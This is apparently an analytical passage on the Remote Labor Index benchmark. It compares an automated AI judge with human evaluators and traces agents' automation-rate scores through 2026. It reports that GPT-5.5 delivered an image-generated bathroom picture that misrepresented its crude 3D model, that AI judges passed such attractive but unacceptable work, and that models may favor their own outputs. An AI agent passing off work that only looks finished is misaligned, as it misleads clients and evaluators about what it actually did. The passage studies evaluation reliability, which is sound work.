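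The totals do show that the judge got worse at rejecting bad work. Its scores for the new models correspond to 43 and 45 passes out of 240, whereas people passed 15 and 20. Even if the judge's 43 passes for GPT-5.5 included all 15 of the acceptable deliverables, it must have passed at least 28 of the 225 that people failed:

28 ÷ 225 ≈ 12.4%

The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 gives at least 11.4%. For the earlier models the figure was at most about 3.4%, even if every one of the judge's passes was wrong. So the judge was at least three times as likely to pass unacceptable work from the new models as from the old ones.

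### The bathroom picture

GPT-5.5's bathroom picture for the apartment renovation shows how this can happen. 3D software normally computes such a picture, called a render, from a 3D model of the room, so a good render is evidence of a good model. GPT-5.5 made its attractive picture with an image generator instead, and its 3D model was crude.

The picture is of limited use to the client. A designer needs a working model to see the room from the doorway or try the sink on another wall. The room in the picture also may not have the same dimensions as the real one.

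To catch the fake, a judge has to find the 3D file, open it, turn the view to match the picture and notice that the two rooms differ. A judge that looks only at the picture will probably be impressed. The Center for AI Safety argues that an AI judge won't make this check if it can't reliably operate 3D software. It offers the bathroom as an illustration and doesn't report what verdict its judge gave.

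With weaker agents, a judge could often skip the check and still be right. If an agent rendered its own bad model, the picture looked bad too. Agents could use image generators in 2025, but the resulting images were often easy to recognize, like those of the house that changed between views. The researchers therefore tuned the threshold on work whose appearance was a fairly good guide to its quality. As the work came to look better, more bad work could pass the same threshold. A higher threshold would let less work pass, but it wouldn't help the judge tell a real render from a fake one.

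The critic agent that sent work back for revision in the July tests may have added to the problem. It would mainly have removed faults that an AI notices, so a larger share of the faults left for the judge would be ones that an AI tends to miss. The Center doesn't discuss this, and testing it would require judging the same model's work with and without the critic.

Better tools could probably solve the bathroom case. A script could render every delivered 3D model from a few standard angles and give the AI judge the images, so it wouldn't have to operate the software. It is less obvious how tools could help it evaluate a game that becomes frustrating only after ten minutes.

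### The right order at the wrong level

The judge did much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, on a scale where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. If that figure covers the six models in the experiment, swapping two pairs of neighbors would produce about the same correlation. Those swaps were probably among the four earlier models, whose human scores were so close that their true order is uncertain.

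Dividing the judge's scores by a constant wouldn't give reliable automation rates, because the overestimate already differed between the two new models and can't stay the same as scores rise. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, and an overestimate of two and a half times would put it above 100%. Researchers would need human verdicts to estimate a new correction for each generation of models.

Other tests also suggest that a judge can rank work well and still score it too high or too low. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven AI graders marked student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74, but were 41 points lower on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points lower on average but had the lowest correlation,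 at 0.46. Matching the average, as the RLI threshold did, does not guarantee that a judge can tell good work from bad.

All seven graders were too harsh, so AI judges aren't always lenient. The automated judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) erred in the other direction, by 6.4 percentage points on average. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, a stronger underlying model made the judge stricter but didn't change the ranking of the three agents. A stronger model might also reduce the leniency seen in RLI, though spreadsheets are much easier for an AI to inspect than animations.

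OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval was less reliable than people even at choosing between two deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues built it from GPT-5 and used it to compare a model's work with a professional's. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The gap of about 5 points understates the difference, because the measure gives half credit when one judgment is a tie and the other is a preference. A grader that always answered "tie" would therefore score at least 50%. OpenAI's grader scored 15.7 points above that floor, about a quarter less than the experts' 20.8.

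Agreement was highest on the work of less capable models, which is easier to tell apart from a professional's. It was lower on the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favor their own responses. The grader also had practical limits. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they needed internet access or programming languages other than Python, and the grader handled sounds other than speech poorly. That would be a considerable problem in RLI, where about 6% of the projects are music compositions and others involve sound effects or mixing. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for human experts and still recommends using them.

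RLI takes a majority vote among its evaluators. Doing the same with repeated verdicts from one AI judge would help only if the judge made different mistakes each time, and often it doesn't. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares an AI judge with the built-in scoring of a benchmark for customer-service agents. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, yet it passed 929 of the 1,007 agent runs that the built-in scoring had failed. The benchmark may have failed some of those runs in error, but either way, repeating the judge's verdicts would hardly change the result.

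Adding a second AI judge may not help much either. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a study of agents that reuse neuroscience data, AI judges' ratings correlated with a human evaluator's at only about 0.25, compared with 0.61 between two humans. Showing the judges a human solution raised their correlation to about 0.50, which supports giving an RLI judge the reference deliverable. But one judge that had seen the solution agreed more closely with another AI judge (0.73) than with the humans, so the judges probably shared some mistakes.

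### Narrower questions

AI judges can be very accurate when the questions are specific enough. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, tested a judge on professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts, maps and medical images. Their Google DeepMind benchmark has 200 tasks, most of which require a finished document, spreadsheet, presentation, image or web page. The judge checks the layout on rendered pages and runs code to check what a picture doesn't show, such as spreadsheet formulas.

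Three experts graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had made it. The judge agreed with them on 96.2% of the criteria (Cohen's kappa 0.91), and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. RLI's 94.4% was mainly due to nearly everything failing, but this result wasn't, because the researchers kept a balanced mix of passes and fails.

The questions were much easier to answer than RLI's, though. A task has about 71 criteria on average, each stating the value or property the judge should find. The judge doesn't need the task's input files. The experts almost never disagreed, which suggests that the criteria left little to their judgment. An RLI judge has to decide whether a client would accept an animation, and a list of criteria may not settle that.

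Small errors also matter more under a pass-or-fail rule. Singh and colleagues calculate a weighted average of the criteria, so a few wrong verdicts barely change a task's score. Suppose instead that a deliverable had to meet all 71 criteria, and that the judge's errors were independent and equally likely on each. The chance that it would agree with an expert on every one is:

0.962⁷¹ ≈ 6%

The same calculation gives about 87% for two experts. A bad deliverable usually fails several criteria, so a judge that makes one mistake will usually still reject it. But one mistake is enough to reject a perfect deliverable, and a judge that is right 96% of the time would make about three mistakes per deliverable.

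### What an automated judge is good for

The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people in measuring absolute capability. That seems right. A developer can use inflated scores to tell whether a new version of an agent is better than the last one, provided the scores are inflated about equally for both. That assumption is safer for two similar agents than for an old model and a much newer one.

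Direct comparisons don't need a pass threshold. *WorkFactory* (2026) uses an AI judge to choose between two anonymous submissions for a GDPval task, then calculates Elo scores from the choices. Its strongest model scored 1,612, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,594 to 1,631. The interval can be this narrow because an AI can make many comparisons cheaply. However, it reflects chance in the selection of tasks and wouldn't reveal a judge's general bias toward attractive pictures. Training an agent to score well with such a judge might well lead to more fake renders.

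When measuring the automation rate, an automated judge could also screen the deliverables first, so that people evaluate only those it passed. For GPT-5.5, people would evaluate 43 deliverables instead of 240. At the October 2025 average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation, with two evaluations per deliverable, skipping the other 197 would save about 75 hours.

But this works only if the judge rarely rejects acceptable work, and the Center's totals don't show whether it does. People could check a random sample of the rejected deliverables, but a small sample could miss the judge's mistakes. If the judge had wrongly rejected ten of the 197 deliverables, a sample of 50 would miss all ten about 5% of the time. Counting those ten as acceptable would raise a score from 6.25% to 10.4%, so people would have to check many more than 50 to report a precise automation rate.

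## Scores under the same standard through 2026

The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 4.2% in the months after the study appeared, then to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. The definition of a pass did not change, but the later agents had better models and more time, money and software. The researchers have also published much less about how people judged the later agents' work.

The last column of this table gives the whole number of passes out of 240 that best matches each score:

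| Date of score | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
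| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| By November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale AI doesn't date its leaderboard entries, but the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fall between November 1, 2025 and the Center for AI Safety's July update. The first date is part of the full name Scale AI lists for Opus 4.5, and the Center called Opus 4.6's score the previous record in the July update. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent product for office work.

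The early rise could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, calculated by the Wilson method, runs from 2.3% to 7.5%, which includes Manus's original score. Newer models didn't consistently do better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed three projects, half as many as Manus had in October 2025, and three successive versions of Manus passed six, six and seven.

The July scores show a much clearer improvement. Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 11.8% to 21.0%, entirely above Opus 4.6's. The Center wrote that the best score had "more than quadrupled" in under eight months, which is an understatement, since 15.8% is more than six times 2.5%.

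### The interrupted test of Claude Fable 5

The Center first reported a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, which newsletters such as Import AI (2026) repeated. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model when evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), attributed the interruption to export controls. It also reported the Center's explanation that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels, so leaving them out should not have biased the score much.

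The Center added that the score would still be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed every missing project. Both percentages correspond to 35 passes:

35 ÷ 218 ≈ 16.1%

35 ÷ 240 ≈ 14.6%

At the other extreme, passing all 22 would have given 23.8%.

The Center and Scale AI now list 15.8%, without explaining the change. Most likely the agent attempted the other 22 projects once Anthropic had restored access to the model, and passed three of them, bringing its total to 38 out of 240. Three out of 22 is 13.6%, close to its success rate on the rest. This is an inference, and other explanations would also fit the numbers. If evaluators had added only four projects and the agent had failed them all, 35 passes out of 222 would also round to 15.8%. Either way, the interruption hardly affected the result.

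### The November scores

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The product page lists Fable 5.2's RLI score of 41.3% alongside the scores of Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The page leaves the space for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon score blank.

Fable 5.2 is far ahead of the other models, with a confidence interval from 35.2% to 47.6%. The order of the other recent models is uncertain because Fable 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are within 13 projects of one another and their intervals overlap.

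Anthropic's product page doesn't name the evaluators or describe the setup, and cites the Fable 5.2 system card for its methods. Scale Labs probably judged this work too. It ran the manual evaluations in July, and Anthropic could not have run the test without the benchmark's owners because most of the projects are private. Hinchcliffe (2026) credits Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety beneath a chart of the new score in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, though perhaps only for creating the benchmark.

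The percentages also suggest that all four models were tested on all 240 projects. Each one matches a whole number of passes out of 240. A random percentage with one decimal place has only about a 24% chance of matching, and the chance that all four would match is about 0.3%. With 230 projects, only two of the four scores would match.

The four models may not have been tested with the same setup. Anthropic said in the Fable 5.1 system card that it usually takes other developers' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the tests itself. If it took GPT-6 Astra's score from one of those sources, the score could come from a separate evaluation with different software or a different budget.

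The product page labels Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% "High effort", a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a task. The other models ran at their highest available setting. Fable 5.2 has at least one higher setting, which Anthropic used for a coding benchmark, so it may be able to score higher.

### How a score can double in ten weeks

Fable 5.2 passed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, but that doesn't mean its work was twice as good. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a moderate gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of complete successes. If every project had ten independent parts, an agent that got each part right 84.2% of the time would score about the same as Fable 5.1, and one that managed 91.5% would score about the same as Fable 5.2:

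0.842¹⁰ ≈ 17.9%

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 41.1%

The error rate per part would fall by a little under half. Real projects are less simple than this, but another result on Anthropic's page fits the explanation. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 raised the rubric score only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Its tasks differ from RLI's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fable 5.2 may also have improved most at the kinds of work in RLI. Anthropic describes it as its best model for designing objects and mentions interactive 3D worlds, animations, and educational videos with sound. In October 2025, agents often failed because they couldn't see what was wrong with their own pictures. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1.

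Better vision can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the chart test, almost as much as Fable 5.2, but passed only half as many RLI projects. Noticing that a ring has clumsy prongs doesn't help an agent much if it can't model better ones.

### Longer sessions, more software and a critic

By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had also given the agents much more time and computing power. In the October 2025 tests, a desktop session ended after one hour by default. In July, agents had up to 24 hours per project and could use an Nvidia A100, a powerful processor, for jobs such as rendering 3D scenes or encoding video.

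The Center ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents. It added a tool that let the models take screenshots, click and type. Every agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D work, Inkscape for vector graphics, Kdenlive for video editing and MuseScore for sheet music. An agent working on the tree-care advertisement could therefore animate the scenes, edit them to fit the voiceover and watch the result.

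The Center found the critic agent, which sent work back for revision, especially useful but doesn't report how many more deliverables passed because of it. A critic should be good at catching missing files, truncated videos and files that won't open. Between 40% and 53% of the deliverables in October 2025 had faults of that kind. Fixing them wouldn't always lead to a pass, because a complete video can still look bad.

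The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. The Center allowed Fable 5 more because Anthropic charges more for each token, the unit of text developers bill by. The Center chose both limits so that few runs would reach them, so the higher limits may have mattered less than the longer sessions and the critic, which gave agents a reason to spend more.

The average AI deliverable cost $2.34 in October 2025, whereas a $150 budget is three-quarters of the median human price of $200. On some of the cheaper projects, an agent that used its whole budget would have cost more than the professional did. The automation rate would still count such a project as a success, although a client would have no financial reason to choose the AI. The Center doesn't report what the July agents spent on average, so it's unclear how often this happened.

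The Center introduced the new setup and the new models together, so the scores alone don't separate their effects. OpenAI's results allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5, with the new setup, passed only nine more projects than its predecessor GPT-5.2 did in its best result, so the better setup and better model together added about nine passes. Claude Fable 5 passed 28 more projects than Opus 4.6. If the setup helped both model families equally, it would account for at most about a third of that gap.

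That assumption may be wrong. A stronger model can use Blender better, and a critic built on it would catch more mistakes, so the same setup could help Fable 5 more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents also differ, and the figure of nine is imprecise because there were so few passes.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared more directly, because both ran in Claude Code with the same applications, time limit and critic arrangement. Fable 5 passed 18 more projects. Its larger budget might explain a few of those, but most runs of either model should have finished within their limits, so most of the difference is probably due to Fable 5 being the better model.

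The rise from July to November is harder to explain. Anthropic had cut the price of output from $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 to $40 for Fable 5.2, so if the budget was still $150, it would buy 25% more output. That seems far too little to account for 56 extra passes, but other parts of the setup may have changed as well.

### Whether AI work could pass at all

The October 2025 scores were low enough to raise reasonable doubts about whether the test was fair. Evaluators almost certainly knew which version was the AI's, and they compared it with an experienced freelancer's finished work. The AI agent also could not ask the client questions. If these conditions had made a pass nearly impossible, better models would have scored little higher.

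Fable 5.2 passed 99 projects, which answers most of that objection. If the judging was sound, those 99 briefs gave an agent enough information to do the job, and evaluators were willing to accept AI work. The October agents must have failed the great majority of the same projects because their work was bad.

Even a competent freelancer might fail some of the other 141 projects, because they could still include some with an unclear brief or an unusually good reference deliverable. A list of the projects that at least one agent has passed would help to identify these. For example, if Opus 5.5 passed some projects that Fable 5.2 failed, then current AI can complete more than 99. The published scores give only each agent's total.

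There is also little sign that the Center had become lenient by July. It showed three examples of Fable 5's work: the engagement ring, the tree-care advertisement and the apartment renovation. It praised the smoother animation, more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, but wrote that a client would not accept any of the three examples as finished work.

### Whether the judging kept pace

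Mazeika and colleagues predicted in 2025 that evaluation would take longer and evaluators would agree less often as AI work improved. The Center's July update gives neither a new agreement figure nor an average evaluation time, so it doesn't show whether they were right. Scale AI's leaderboard page still lists the old 94.4% agreement figure along with Fable 5's score.

The prediction is plausible, because passes take longer than fails. Suppose that a pass takes the full 20 minutes that the original instructions allowed, and that a fail takes about 11.2 minutes, which would reproduce the October average of 11.4. With Fable 5.2's pass rate, the average would be:

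0.413 × 20 + 0.587 × 11.2 ≈ 14.8 minutes

Three evaluations of each of the 240 deliverables would then take about 178 hours, compared with 137 hours at the October average. The real increase is probably larger, since the remaining faults are likely harder to find.

Agreement between evaluators could fall by about nine points, from 94.4% to 85%, even as they became better at distinguishing good work from bad. If they passed about 41% of the work, they would agree by chance only 51.5% of the time, so 85% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.69. The original 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.41 if each evaluator passed 5% of the work.

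The more serious worry is that evaluators might pass bad work because it looks good, as the automated judge did with the July models. If they wrongly pass a share *f* of unacceptable deliverables and never reject an acceptable one, the true rate is:

True rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 10%, Fable 5.2's true rate would be about 35%. Such errors could explain its whole lead over Fable 5.1 only if evaluators passed about 28% of Fable 5.2's unacceptable work and none of Fable 5.1's. That difference is hard to believe when human evaluators follow the same instructions, so most of the improvement is probably real, even if the score is too high.

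Judging could also be stricter if evaluators opened the files in professional applications, as the Center now considers necessary, because the web-based viewer hides some faults. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a machine-written news brief, describes the July judging as blind, but nothing in the Center's own account supports this.

Auditing the passes has also become a larger job. The researchers re-examined every pass in October 2025, when the six agents' scores came to 25 passes in total. The four models in Anthropic's November comparison have 243 between them. Checking each for 20 minutes would take 81 hours, which is manageable for organizations of this size, but there is no mention of such an audit in the Center's update or on Anthropic's product page.

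Measuring evaluator agreement again would take less work. Two new evaluators could each judge the same 60 Fable 5.2 deliverables in about 20 hours. If they agreed on 85% of them, the margin of error would be about plus or minus nine percentage points.
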